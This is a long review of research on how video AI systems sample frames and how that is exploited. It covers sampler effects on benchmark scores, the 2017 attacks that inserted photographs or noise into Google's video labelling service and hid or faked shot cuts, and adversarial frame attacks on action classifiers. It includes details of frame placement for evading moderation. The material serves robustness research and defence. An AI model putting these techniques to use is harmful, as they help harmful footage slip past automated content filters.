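The two versions differ in training as well as frame rate, so these gains don't isolate the effect of reading more frames. In a more direct test, the finished F-16 model read Video-MME at 8 fps, with each frame repeated to fill the gaps, and its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 63.9%. A higher frame rate doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues shrank each frame's features before merging the frames, the 16 fps version scored 60.8%, below the 62.3% of a 1 fps version with the same change. Shrinking the features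 early had apparently removed the small differences between frames that make a high rate useful.

### The same model with different samplers

Published scores often come from different samplers, which makes models hard to compare. In *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025) ran four small models on the same frames from Video-MME and MVBench, whose clips average 16 seconds. They tried the first frame alone, the centre frame alone, uniform sampling at 2 fps with at most 96 frames, and two samplers that pick up to 96 frames by content.

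Switching among the three multi-frame samplers changed a model's accuracy by 1.0 to 4.4 points. Uniform sampling was best for all four models on Video-MME but for only two on MVBench. On MVBench, MaxInfo, a content-based sampler, raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 64.3% to 68.4%.

These differences are large enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. In the published MVBench results, Ovis2-2B scored 64.9%, with its developers giving it at most 12 frames, behind Qwen2.5-VL-3B at 67.0% and InternVL3-2B at 70.0%. When all three used the same uniform sampler, Ovis2-2B came first at 65.8%, although the three scored within two points of one another.

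### Stable scores, changing answers

A uniform grid has a starting point and a spacing, but benchmark protocols usually don't specify the starting point, so it depends on the code. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept each model and the number of frames fixed and changed only the starting point. They used eight frames per video and about 600 questions from Video-MME, MVBench and EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos. A model's choice also depends on the order of the answer options, so they asked each question with ten different orders and took the most common answer.

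Moving from one starting point to another changed this answer on 15% to 20% of the questions, depending on the model, but changed accuracy by less than two points. For one EgoSchema clip, a model gave the same answer under all ten option orders at one starting point, then switched to another answer, again the same under all ten orders, at a different starting point.

Some of this instability doesn't come from the choice of frames. Running the same input again changed 2.3% of answers for Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because computation on graphics processors isn't fully repeatable. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues split the ten option orders into two sets of five, the answers from the two sets differed on about 19% of questions even with the same starting point. Changing the starting point added six to nine percentage points. On many of the questions where the answer changed, the model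 was therefore already close to choosing a different option.

Reading more frames makes a model's answers depend less on the starting point, but doesn't remove the dependence. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on EgoSchema, the share of answers that changed between two starting points fell from 24.0% with four frames to 12.4% with 32. On Video-MME, it fell from 34.7% to 22.1%. Trying more starting points reveals more changes. With eight frames and thirteen starting points, 49.3% of the model's answers changed at least once.

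Existing evaluation programs already differ in which frames they read. Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared four samplers in current use, all called "uniform", though one reads the start of each interval and another reads the middle. With the same model, the samplers led to different answers on 23.6% of questions, but the scores differed by only 0.7 points.

The scores stay flat because, over hundreds of videos, moving the grid of sampled frames adds roughly as many events as it drops. If a fraction R of the questions go from wrong to right and a fraction H go from right to wrong, accuracy changes by only R − H, although a fraction R + H of the questions switched between right and wrong.

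*Stable Curves, Unstable Items* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares uniform with random frame sampling. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 786 questions about Video-MME's short videos, using 64 frames from each video. It scored 73.92% with uniform frames and 74.05% with random ones. Switching from uniform to random frames changed 18 answers from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right, together 4.7% of the questions. With a third sampler included, correctness depended on the sampler for 88 questions, or 11.2%.

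Zhu, Wang and colleagues found a much higher rate, with 24.2% of answers changing between two random sets of eight frames. But they used far fewer frames and counted every changed answer, including those that went from one wrong option to another.

Average accuracy alone doesn't show how many individual answers change when a model reads different frames. *Before It Fades* (2026) randomly moved the sampled positions around a uniform grid on TempCompass, a benchmark about changes over time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 73.39% on the original grid and 73.50% and 73.52% on the altered ones. Anywhere from a few answers to hundreds could have changed.

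### The case for reading few frames

Many questions about videos can be answered from a few frames. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) trained a model on one frame per video and found that it did surprisingly well at answering questions and at matching videos to text. The model combined several frames when tested, so the result is more about how many frames are needed in training than at test time. The paper attributes the model's performance partly to benchmarks that focus mostly on static objects and scenes.

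Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. *VideoKR* (2026) gave leading models one randomly chosen frame per question, and they correctly answered more than 35% of the questions in MMVU and VideoMMMU, two benchmarks that require specialist knowledge. The models may not have needed the frame for many of these questions. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 115 video benchmarks, found that Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 49% of a sample of MMVU questions with no video, 56% with one frame and 71% with 32.

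The audit found large differences between benchmarks. On the CAViAR benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 26% without video, 73% with one frame and 71% with 32, so a single frame was enough. This is unusual, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy with one frame came within five points of its accuracy with 32 on only eight of 78 benchmarks.

Across 51 benchmarks, models that read only a short stretch, a tenth of the video, kept a median of 78% of their full-video accuracy, and models that read the frames in shuffled order kept 96%. Lucky guesses inflate these percentages. A model that scores 60% on four-option questions with the full video would score 25% by guessing at random, which is 42% of its full-video accuracy.

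Long videos benefit more from extra frames. Song and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. On 18 of them, accuracy rose by at least five points as the number of frames increased from 32, and on nine it was still rising at 600, the maximum per request. *TempCore* (2025) examined individual questions and found that only a minority both require the video and depend on which frames the model reads.

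Reading few frames also saves time. In the tests by Brkic and colleagues, each model answered the Video-MME questions in about 20 minutes or less from single frames and in five to seven hours from up to 96 uniform frames. The content-based samplers took more than 21 hours, mostly because they first had to examine up to 1,000 frames per video. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy peaked at about 62% with 256 uniform frames and was slightly lower with 600.

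Extra frames can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Sun and colleagues tested four models on four sets of questions, first with text alone and then with 16, 32 and 64 frames. Between 12.5% and 25.5% of the questions were answered correctly at one setting and incorrectly at a higher one. The extra frames may distract the model, or it may be guessing, in which case it will sometimes be right with 16 frames and wrong with 32 by chance. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the short videos, 69 questions were answered correctly with less input but incorrectly with 64 frames. A different sampler corrected 20 of those answers, so some of the losses were due to which frames the model read.

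### When someone chooses where the event falls

In an ordinary benchmark, an event's position in the video is unrelated to the sampling grid. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions each depend on a single second of video, and the sampler misses all 20. The score falls by at most two percentage points, about as much as it changes when the grid shifts. But an editor who wants to deceive the system needs only one video like those 20, and can make one. Average accuracy therefore puts no limit on how often the system fails when an editor chooses the event's position.

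In the two-action videos that Cao and colleagues built for *Caved or Convinced*, the position of the sampled frames determines whether a model has any evidence of the actions. The actions last between 1.8 and 4.5 seconds, and the frames are 5 to 11 seconds apart, so the same number of frames can catch both actions or miss both, depending on where sampling starts. When the frames caught both, five of the nine models could tell which action came first. On ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, shifting the frames changes average accuracy by less than two points.

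The share of answers that flip doesn't measure this risk either. An answer can flip to any of the options, while an editor usually wants a particular result, such as a harmful clip passing as harmless. An editor can also add a new event that is shorter than the gap between sampled frames.

Low sensitivity to the sampler can be a sign of a weak model. On 1,000 questions about brief events in *Moment-Video*, three different samplers, each supplying 64 frames, gave Qwen3.6-27B scores between 20.5% and 21.4%, and Gemma-4-31B scores between 24.0% and 25.0%. Both models got most of the answers wrong even though all three samplers had captured more than 90% of the events.

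## Tests of Google's video labelling service in 2017

In spring 2017, researchers at the University of Washington tested whether an editor could control the output of Cloud Video Intelligence, a commercial service that Google had just opened to outside developers in a trial version. For each submitted video, the service returned labels for the whole video, the points where one shot (a continuous stretch of footage from one camera) changes to the next, and labels for each shot. The researchers couldn't see the service's code or models, so they submitted altered videos and compared the results.

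### A photograph every two seconds

For *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) took three sample videos from Google's demonstration website, called *Animals*, *GoogleFiber* and *JaneGoodall*. They first checked that the service labelled the originals accurately. For *Animals*, it returned seven labels, including "Wildlife", "Zoo" and "Tourism". They then inserted a photograph of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop into each video once every two seconds, which is one frame in 50 at 25 fps. In all twelve combinations of video and photograph, the labels for the whole video described only the photograph.

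The team had to insert one photograph per second to change all the labels for individual shots. In April, they repeated the whole-video test at this higher rate for a second paper, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, which appeared in August. The table gives the service's top label and its confidence score.

| Photograph | One every two seconds (March) | One every second (April) |
|---|---|---|
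| Car | "Audi", 98% for all three videos | "Audi", 98% for all three videos |
| Building | "Building", 89%, for *Animals*; "Classical architecture", 95%, for the others | "Building", 97%, for *Animals*; "Classical architecture", 95%, for the others |
| Plate of food | "Pasta" or "Noodle", 99% | "Pasta" or "Noodle", 99% |
| Laptop | "Laptop", 91% for all three videos | "Laptop", 98% for all three videos |

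The confidence depends on the photograph much more than on the video around it. In March the team wrote only that the photographs had to be "in appropriate places", and Quartz's *Artificial intelligence used by Google to scan videos could easily be tricked* reported that they hadn't worked out why the method succeeded. The August paper explains this by identifying which frames the service read.

### Which frames the service read

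Hosseini and colleagues first submitted the same videos several times. The service returned identical labels, confidence scores and shot changes each time, so random variation in the service could not explain any difference between the results for two videos.

Next they made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building. The service returned ten labels, all related to buildings. When they replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car, all the labels changed to car labels, such as "Audi", "Sedan" and "Bumper". They then tried replacing only the second frame of every second, then only the third, and so on up to the last. The service returned building labels for all of these videos.

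Each altered video contained the same number of car pictures, so only their position could explain the difference. At 25 fps, the car made up 4% of the frames in every version, so a service that gave every frame equal weight should have produced much the same labels for all of them. The researchers concluded that the service read the first frame of each second and ignored the rest. They repeated the experiment on videos with different content, lengths, frame rates, quality and compression formats, and got the same result.

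The unread frames could still have a slight effect on the labels. In the published results, the video with cars in second position got the same ten labels as the original, but "Architecture" and "Courthouse" had swapped places. If the service listed labels by confidence, some scores must have changed slightly. Re-encoding could explain this, since it makes small changes to neighbouring frames.

The experiment also changed only one position at a time, so it can't rule out that the service read other frames but gave them too little weight to affect the labels. Changing all the other frames at once would be a stricter test. The researchers state that two videos that share only the first frame of each second get the same set of labels, which would amount to that test, but they don't report how many pairs they tried.

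The small number of videos doesn't seriously weaken the evidence for the sampling rule, because a program that reads the first frame of each second in several dissimilar files probably does so in most files. Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels* also supports the rate. It describes the service as labelling individual frames "with one frame per second sampling", but doesn't specify which frame of the second the service reads.

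### How large a share of the frames is enough

Because the service read only the first frame of every second, putting a photograph in each of those frames replaces all of its input. Inserting the photograph every two seconds replaces half. The table adds two results from the August paper, assuming 25 fps throughout.

| Where the photograph goes | Share of the frames read | Labels for the whole video |
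|---|---|---|
| First frame of every second | 100% | Photograph only |
| First frame of every other second | 50% | Photograph only |
| Less often than every two seconds | Under 50% | Photograph and original content, for some videos |
| Two random frames in every second | 8% on average | Mostly the original labels, none from the photograph |

The second row doesn't fit either of two simple rules for combining the scores of individual frames. If the service had averaged the scores, halving the number of laptop pictures would have roughly halved the confidence in "Laptop", from 98% to about 49%, but it fell only to 91%. If the service had taken the maximum, the original labels would have stayed in the list alongside "Laptop". A network that averages the frames' visual features and then scores the average could produce this result, because a strong enough feature can produce a confident label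 even at half strength. However, the two measurements come from different months, and Google may have changed the model in between.

The choice of pictures may also have helped. Each photograph showed one easily recognised object and stayed the same each time it appeared, while the frames of the original videos varied. Displacing the original labels might be harder in a video that shows a single subject throughout. Hosseini and colleagues write that the method worked consistently on several videos with different characteristics, but they give detailed results for only three and no overall success rate. This limited reporting matters more here than for the sampling rule, because the share of frames a photograph needs could easily vary between videos.

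### Blended pictures and noise

The researchers also tried to make the altered frames harder to see by blending each one with the photograph instead of replacing it. The blend was 75% video frame and 25% photograph, so it looked like the original frame with a faint image over it. The service still returned only labels that described the photograph.

In another test, the researchers applied impulse noise to the first frame of every second instead of inserting a foreign picture. Impulse noise sets randomly chosen pixels to the darkest or brightest possible value. With 5% noise, the service returned labels unrelated to the video. Of the noise types they tried, impulse noise had the largest effect for the least visible change.

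These two results have different causes. When a photograph of a laptop replaces every frame that the service reads, "Laptop" correctly describes those frames, and the error comes from how the service selects them. When noise causes a recognisable frame to be labelled wrongly, the image recogniser has failed. The same team found this weakness in Google's service for still images. According to the University of Washington, that service returned irrelevant labels and failed to detect faces or text after the team added a small amount of noise. Sampling makes the weakness easier to exploit in video, because an editor has to add noise to only one frame in 25.

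The service did resist adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes meant to mislead a classifier. When the team tested videos made of these images, the labels remained correct. They had no access to Google's model, so they can't have calculated the changes for it specifically.

The effect on the service is more certain than how much a viewer would notice. At 25 fps a single frame lasts 40 milliseconds. Hosseini and colleagues cite research that people need about 50 milliseconds to comprehend each image in a rapid series, and conclude, without reporting a test on viewers, that a viewer would not take in the photograph. They also cite a 2014 experiment by Mary Potter and colleagues on detecting meaning in pictures shown for only 13 milliseconds each. Even a viewer who could not identify the picture might see a flash every second and know that something was wrong with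 the video.

### Shot detection

Shot detection used frames that had no effect on the labels. In the video of the building, each replaced frame produced a shot change, whatever its position within the second, so the service reported 60 shots in one minute of a still picture. When the cars were in any position but the first, the service labelled all 60 shots as a building.

To study how Google's service detects shots, the researchers wrote their own shot detector. It converts each frame to greyscale and makes a histogram of how many pixels have each shade. It then adds up the differences between the histograms of neighbouring frames and reports a new shot wherever this total peaks above a fixed threshold. The researchers set the threshold by looking at several videos, and the program discards shots shorter than ten frames. On the three sample videos, the shot changes it found mostly coincided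 with Google's.

The researchers used their own shot-detection program as a stand-in for Google's detector. To hide a cut, they blended the frames around it into a quick fade until their program no longer reported a change. After they did this at every cut in the three sample videos, Google's service reported a single shot for each. Creating a false cut was easier. They brightened one frame of the building video by 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference that is hard to see, and the service reported a shot change there.

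Reading more frames is therefore not enough to make a system reliable. The shot detector used the frames that the labeller skipped, yet small changes to a few of them misled it. However, because it read those frames, its output did show signs of the inserted photographs. A video with a cut every second and labels for only one subject is unusual, so an operator who compared the two outputs could have identified many of the altered videos. Hosseini and colleagues had already noted in March that inserting photographs completely changed the reported shots.

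For shot detection, they propose sampling frames at random, at a higher rate such as 10 fps, and comparing the sampled frames with one another. At that rate, the detector would read any single brightened frame in a 25 fps video only 40% of the time. They also suggest averaging the results of several runs. However, this detector may miss very short shots and can no longer give the exact moment of a cut. They do not report testing it.

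### Random sampling as a remedy

For the labels, the proposed remedy is to keep reading one frame per second but choose it at random, so that an editor can't know which frame to replace. The researchers couldn't change Google's sampler, so they tested the idea indirectly by replacing two random frames in every second of video with the photograph. The service returned mostly the same labels as for the original video, and none of them described the photograph.

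Both procedures give the service the same chance of reading a replaced frame. Suppose a second of video has 25 frames and the editor replaces two. If the service always reads the first frame and the editor picks two positions at random, the chance is 2/25, or 8%. It is also 2/25 if the editor picks two fixed positions and the service reads one frame at random. With a fresh draw every second, the number of replaced frames that the service reads in a whole video follows the same distribution in both cases.

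For a one-minute video, an average of 4.8 of the 60 frames read are the photograph, and the chance of reading it at least once is over 99%. So the service almost certainly read the photograph in a video of that length, and the other frames outweighed it. Random sampling worked in this test because it reduced the photograph's share of the input to a level the service didn't respond to.

The equivalence depends on a fresh draw in every second. A service could instead read frames at equal intervals from a single random starting point, which caught hidden segments best among the methods compared earlier. But if the editor replaced the same two positions in every second, the service would read no photographs 92% of the time and only photographs the other 8%. Although the average share is still 8%, an editor who can submit many copies needs only one to succeed.

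Several things lie outside the test:

- The editor could replace more than two frames per second. The service ignored a photograph that filled 8% of its input and returned nothing else at 50%, but the experiments don't show where between these figures the labels begin to change. More replaced frames are also easier to see.
- The test used complete photographs. Blended pictures are less visible, so an editor could put them in more frames, and the paper reports no test of random sampling against blending or noise.
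- The editor may want to hide something instead of planting it. If harmful footage lasts half a second, a sampler that reads one random frame per second misses it about half the time.

Resisting planted pictures also conflicts with noticing short events. Five seconds of real violence in a one-minute video fill about 8% of the frames read, and at that share the photograph produced no label for the whole video. The violence might still appear in the labels for individual shots, since a separate piece of footage usually forms its own shot.

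Hosseini and colleagues conclude that random sampling would make the service more robust without reducing its performance. Their test supports only part of this conclusion. The service still read the first frame of each second, so the test didn't measure how well it would label ordinary videos from random frames. Sun and colleagues later compared uniform and random frames on a different model and found almost the same average accuracy, although some individual answers changed.

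### Google's response and later changes

Google did not respond to a request for comment from Quartz, or to one from Motherboard in time for publication. The researchers had warned that someone could get an illegal video past a filter by inserting a harmless picture. Quartz first reported that YouTube used the algorithms behind the service, then corrected this to say that YouTube used a separate set and that nobody outside Google knew whether the method would work there. The experiments tested descriptive labels, not decisions to remove a video.

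Google added adult content detection to the service in June 2017, after the tests, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence release notes*. This feature rates individual frames, and the frame times in Google's published examples don't fit the rule that the researchers inferred for labels. In Google's tutorial *Using the Video Intelligence API with Python*, the feature rates ten frames from the first ten seconds of *JaneGoodall*, one in each second but at varying points (the first five are at 0.37, 1.28, 2.27, 3.29 and 4.40 seconds). A response from March 2020 in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos* has similarly uneven times.

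Random sampling within each second would produce such a pattern, but Google does not explain it. The listed times may also be inexact. The shot boundaries in the tutorial imply 25 fps, or one frame every 0.04 seconds, but most of the listed times fall between frames.

The release notes also record that the service left its trial phase in November 2017. In June 2018 Google introduced a new labelling model that also used the soundtrack, and stopped supporting the old one after 90 days. This closed at least one gap the team had found in 2017, when videos with the same pictures but different sound got identical results. Google adjusted shot detection in September 2020 to reduce false positives and announced a new shot-detection model in October 2021. No entry mentions frame sampling or either paper, so it is unclear whether Google ever changed which frame the labeller reads. The 2017 results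 are good evidence about the service in spring of that year, but can't be assumed to hold for the later models.

Google ended support for the service on 14 September 2026 and will shut it down on 14 September 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*. Google recommends that customers move to its Gemini models, which by default also read one frame per second. *ActionAtlas* used much the same method as the Washington team in 2024 to find which frames Gemini 1.5 Pro read.

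## Experiments that change a few frames of an action classifier's input

In the 2017 tests of Google's service, anyone who paused the video on an altered frame could see the inserted photograph. Adversarial perturbations, which are small, calculated changes to the pixels, are harder to spot, but the service resisted them in those tests. Researchers usually limit how much each colour value can change on its scale of 0 to 255, and with video they can also limit how many frames change. Their experiments mostly use action classifiers, which label short clips with actions such as "bench press". Many of the experiments test how few of a classifier's input frames must be altered to change its label.

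In these experiments, the altered frames are nearly always among those the classifier reads. The results therefore measure how sensitive a classifier is to altered frames, but provide little evidence about omission, where an event falls between the sampled frames.

### One frame out of 32 or 40

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked classifiers that read 40 frames of a clip from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 actions. They knew the classifier's weights, so they could calculate which pixel changes would most disrupt its predictions. Changing only the first eight frames gave every test video a wrong label. Changing the first four worked on 91.8% of videos, and the first frame alone on 59.7%. The changes had to be larger when fewer frames were changed. The average change per pixel was 0.07 when all 40 frames could change and 1.93 when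 only one could.

Newer classifiers were more sensitive to changes in a single frame. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested three of them on 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, a standard set of roughly ten-second clips covering 400 actions. Each classifier read 32 frames. The researchers again had access to the weights, and they changed only the frame where each classifier was weakest. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the share of correctly labelled videos that were mislabelled after the change.

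| Largest change to a colour value | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 4 | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 97% |

They also tested whether people noticed the changes. Fifteen participants compared 48 altered clips with the originals, watching each for three seconds. The participants reported a difference less often for these pairs than for pairs of identical clips. When they saw the altered frame as a still picture, they found the larger changes fairly easily. However, the altered clips came from only four videos.

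A single perturbation can also work on many videos, including ones it wasn't calculated from. Hwang and colleagues calculated one from 1,500 videos, limiting changes in pixel values to 32, and added it to one frame of each of 1,000 new videos. It fooled all three classifiers more than 80% of the time.

### Why one frame can have so much influence

Most action classifiers combine information across frames before they produce any score. If they instead scored 32 frames separately and averaged the results, changing one frame could shift the average by at most about three percentage points.

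The classifiers that Wei and colleagues attacked in 2018 use a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order. Its state after each frame depends on that frame and on the previous state, so a change to the first frame can affect the labels of all the later ones. In one example, the network labelled each of the last 20 frames wrongly, even though they were almost unchanged. The effect can fade, as in another video where only the first eight of 40 frames had changed and the network labelled the last four correctly again.

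Replacing the recurrent network with an average of the frames' features made the classifier somewhat harder to fool. When the first 20 frames, half of the input, were altered, the fooling rate was 87.3% for the average and 100% for two kinds of recurrent network with long memory.

I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN use convolution over time, so each output of a layer combines several neighbouring frames. If every layer spans three frames and moves one frame at a time, an altered frame affects three outputs of the first layer, five of the second and up to 2L + 1 after L layers. The change may therefore reach most of the features that the classifier averages over the clip.

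Some frame positions matter far more than others because the network subsamples again internally. In I3D, the first layer spans five frames and moves two frames at a time, and the next layer keeps every second output, so 32 frames are reduced to eight sets of features. The first layer also weights the five frames unequally, with average weights of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. In the outputs that the next layer keeps, the largest weight falls only on frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, and perturbations worked best at these eight positions.

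SlowFast shows a similar pattern for a different reason. One branch of the network reads all 32 frames and the other reads every fourth, so eight frames enter both branches, and the network is more vulnerable at those positions. ir-CSN skips no frames in its early layers and shows no such pattern. With changes of up to 16, a perturbation fooled ir-CSN at least 75.4% of the time at every position.

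### Frames added at the end

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, left the original footage untouched and perturbed only the frames they appended, which were black with the words "thanks for watching". In the example they show, appending the unperturbed frames left the label "BenchPress" unchanged, while appending the perturbed frames changed it to "Surfing".

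The experiments tested six classifiers with 500 videos. Perturbing two of the 28 input frames fooled each classifier on 95% to 100% of the UCF101 videos. Perturbing the original footage worked about as often, but the changes to the cards were only 10% to 60% as large.

The results were less consistent when the same perturbed card had to work on many videos. On UCF101, the fooling rate was at least 96% for four classifiers, but 69% for one and 47% for another. Rates were generally lower when the researchers calculated the perturbation on five classifiers and tested it on the sixth. They ranged from 2% to 78%, and were 21% or less for three of the six classifiers. This was better than perturbing the original frames, which mostly failed altogether, but it hardly supports the paper's claim that the method transfers strongly between networks.

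The classifiers in these tests used only the first 28 frames of a video, and the researchers shortened the footage to 24 frames to make room for the card, so it was always part of the input. If the card came at the end of a real ten-second video, a classifier that uses only the first 28 frames would miss it. A classifier that samples evenly spaced frames, including the last one, would always include the card, though perhaps only once. One that samples the centre of each of 16 equal parts would include the card only if it filled at least the last 1/32 of the video, or about two seconds of a one-minute clip.

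### Choosing key frames without access to the model

An attacker who can't see a classifier's weights has to rely on its outputs. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) assumed that the classifier returns its top label and a confidence score. Their method looks for the frames that matter most and perturbs only those. The classifiers they tested took 16 evenly spaced frames as input.

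In a preliminary test on 30 videos, altering an average of 2.6 out of 16 frames fooled the classifier every time. But the changes to those frames were about twice as large as when the method altered most of the clip. For the main experiments, the researchers chose smaller changes to more frames. On UCF101, the version that selected only frames altered 79% of them for C3D, one of the two classifiers.

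Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to choose which frames to alter, using the classifier's responses as feedback. The method fooled C3D on 86% of UCF101 videos while altering about six frames in 16. A smaller test fixed the share of frames left unaltered, but it used only ten videos, so its results show a trend at most. In that test, the method fooled the classifier on every video when half the frames were unaltered and on 60% of videos when seven tenths were. Forcing the classifier to return one particular wrong label was harder, succeeding on 40% of videos with half the frames unaltered and on none with seven tenths unaltered.

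Such methods need many queries. The 2019 method typically needed more than 8,000 per video to produce any wrong label, and hundreds of thousands to produce a chosen one. *TenAd* (2025) describes this as a limit on the 2019 method's practical use. The method fooled the classifier on every video in its own paper, but on only 49% to 79% of videos when Yan and colleagues limited it to 30,000 queries.

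Newer methods need fewer queries. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that selects both frames and small regions within them. Against three classifiers (TSM, TSN and C3D), variants of the attack succeeded on 81% to 100% of videos, using 238 to 8,710 queries on average. All these methods use the classifier's confidence score, which a moderation system may not reveal.

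### Dropping, freezing and shuffling frames

Tests that damage a clip without any optimisation suggest that this sensitivity does not arise simply because the classifier depends on every frame. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took 1,900 Kinetics videos that four classifiers all labelled correctly. They replaced every frame of each clip with copies of a single frame from it, and compared the effect with that of optimised perturbations. The table gives the percentage of videos that still received the right label.

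| Change to the clip | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one frame throughout | 69.1 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 67.4 |
| Optimised change to all frames | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Optimised change to one frame | 0.4 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Shuffled frames, no perturbation | 97.7 | 95.9 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
| Optimised change to one frame, then shuffled | 97.7 | 95.4 | 86.5 | 48.3 |

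Freezing the clip on one frame removes all motion and the content of every other frame, yet it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 31 to 38 percentage points. A barely visible change to one frame lowered it by 90 points or more. The classifiers don't need most of the frames because the objects and background often identify the action, as a horse and a rider do for "riding or walking with a horse". An optimised change exploits the network's weights, so its effect depends little on how much information the frame carries.

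The damage from unoptimised changes depends on the actions being classified. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022) skipped, froze, shuffled and reversed frames at five levels of severity. On Kinetics-400, most classifiers lost an average of 2 to 5 percentage points of accuracy. Something-Something v2 contains simple actions with everyday objects, and many of these actions become different ones when reversed. On that dataset, SlowFast lost 32 points, about half its accuracy, while X3D lost 23 and TimeSformer lost 11.

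A classifier that stays accurate when frames are missing may therefore still be easy to fool with a planted frame. Video language models show a hint of the same pattern. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 models on questions about videos with reordered or missing frames and, separately, on videos with adversarial changes to key frames. MiniCPM-V-2.6 came 22nd in the first ranking and 1st in the second, while ShareGPT4Video came 2nd and 23rd. The rank correlation across all 23 models is about −0.4, which could be chance with so few models, but it gives no reason to use one test in place of the other.

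### When the classifier reads other frames

A perturbation calculated for one set of frames may fail if the classifier reads a different set. The altered frame may be missing from the input or in a different position.

The last row of the table is relevant to both possibilities. The shuffling defence fills each position with a frame from a few places earlier or later, repeats this ten times and combines the results. It almost completely undid the one-frame attack on I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, though not on X3D. It worked partly because shuffling can leave out the altered frame. For I3D, the defence copies blocks of four frames from up to three positions away. If the altered frame is the 31st, I3D's weakest position, five in nine shuffled copies don't contain it. In the other four, it appears at position 28, 32 or both, and neither is a weak position.

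Hwang and colleagues also isolated the effect of position. They perturbed every frame of a clip, then made a new clip by repeating one of the perturbed frames 32 times. The classifiers labelled 46% to 61% of these new clips correctly, compared with 62% to 69% when the repeated frame was clean. Repeating a perturbed frame did far less harm than the original perturbation, in which each frame's changes suited its position.

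An attacker can plan for an unknown starting point. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang and colleagues considered a classifier that repeatedly reads 32 frames from a continuous stream. They altered four frames in every 32, placed so that at least one would land in a weak position of I3D or SlowFast wherever the reading began. The fooling rate was above 70%, although this took larger changes, of size 32 or more. The attacker must still know the spacing of the frames the classifier reads. For example, if the attacker alters the first four frames in every 32, and I3D reads every second frame instead of every frame, starting from the first, the altered frames land at positions 1, 2, 17 and 18 of its input, none of which is weak.

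The newest results are much less favourable to shuffling. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test program for 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences, with results on 100 videos from Kinetics-400. Under a standard gradient attack, I-FGSM, the classifiers labelled 5.2% of videos correctly without a defence and 5.3% with shuffling. Rotating the picture was the best defence, at 14.0%. Against one other attack, shuffling raised accuracy from 9.2% to 24.9%.

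In the 2021 study, I3D with shuffling was still 94.1% accurate against I-FGSM. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The benchmark allows changes of up to 8 per colour value, up from 4 in the 2021 study, and its attacks take the defence into account where possible. Taking the defence into account may not explain much, because I3D stayed 97.6% accurate when the 2021 study tested it against an attack designed with shuffling in mind. That study also tuned the shuffle separately for each classifier. Its four classifiers aren't among the 19 in the benchmark's main results, and the benchmark's attacks don't include the one-frame, appended-frame or key-frame methods described above. The good results for shuffling may hold only for certain networks and small changes.

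Without a defence, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label succeeded on 49.5% to 76.9% of the videos that each of those 19 classifiers had labelled correctly. High ordinary accuracy gave little protection. The attacks succeeded 68.9% of the time against UniFormerV2, which had the highest accuracy at 86.7%, and 54.9% of the time against TSM, an older network with 63.1% accuracy. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that robustness depends mainly on how a network combines evidence from different frames. In line with this, the attacks succeeded more often, 64.2% of the time, against a version of TSM with an added module that relates distant parts of the clip to one another. But the test used only 100 videos, so this gap of nine points could be partly chance.

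According to VCR-Bench, published robustness figures are hard to compare partly because studies differ in frame sampling, clip length and the spacing between frames. The program records these settings for each run and selects frames by a fixed rule so that others can repeat the results. The published tests apply each perturbation only to the frames it was made for, so they don't show how well it would work with a different sampler.

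Suppose one frame is altered in the middle of a ten-second clip of 250 frames, and a classifier reads 32 consecutive frames from a random starting point. Of the 219 possible starting points, 32 (14.6%) put the altered frame in the input. For I3D, only eight (3.7%) put it in a weak position. Many tests on Kinetics also average the results of ten such readings spread over the clip, as Schiappa and colleagues did, so the altered frame would influence only the one or two readings that contain it.

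## Experiments that insert a short segment into videos read by language models

In a March 2026 paper on harmful content, Cao and colleagues tested whether video language models report violence, crime or pornography that a viewer would easily notice. In most of the tests, the models missed it more than 90% of the time, so an editor may be able to get harmful footage past them without calculating pixel changes. The researchers attribute the misses partly to frame sampling. But the videos were short, so the models must often have received part of the harmful footage and still answered that it wasn't there.

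### Four seconds of harmful footage

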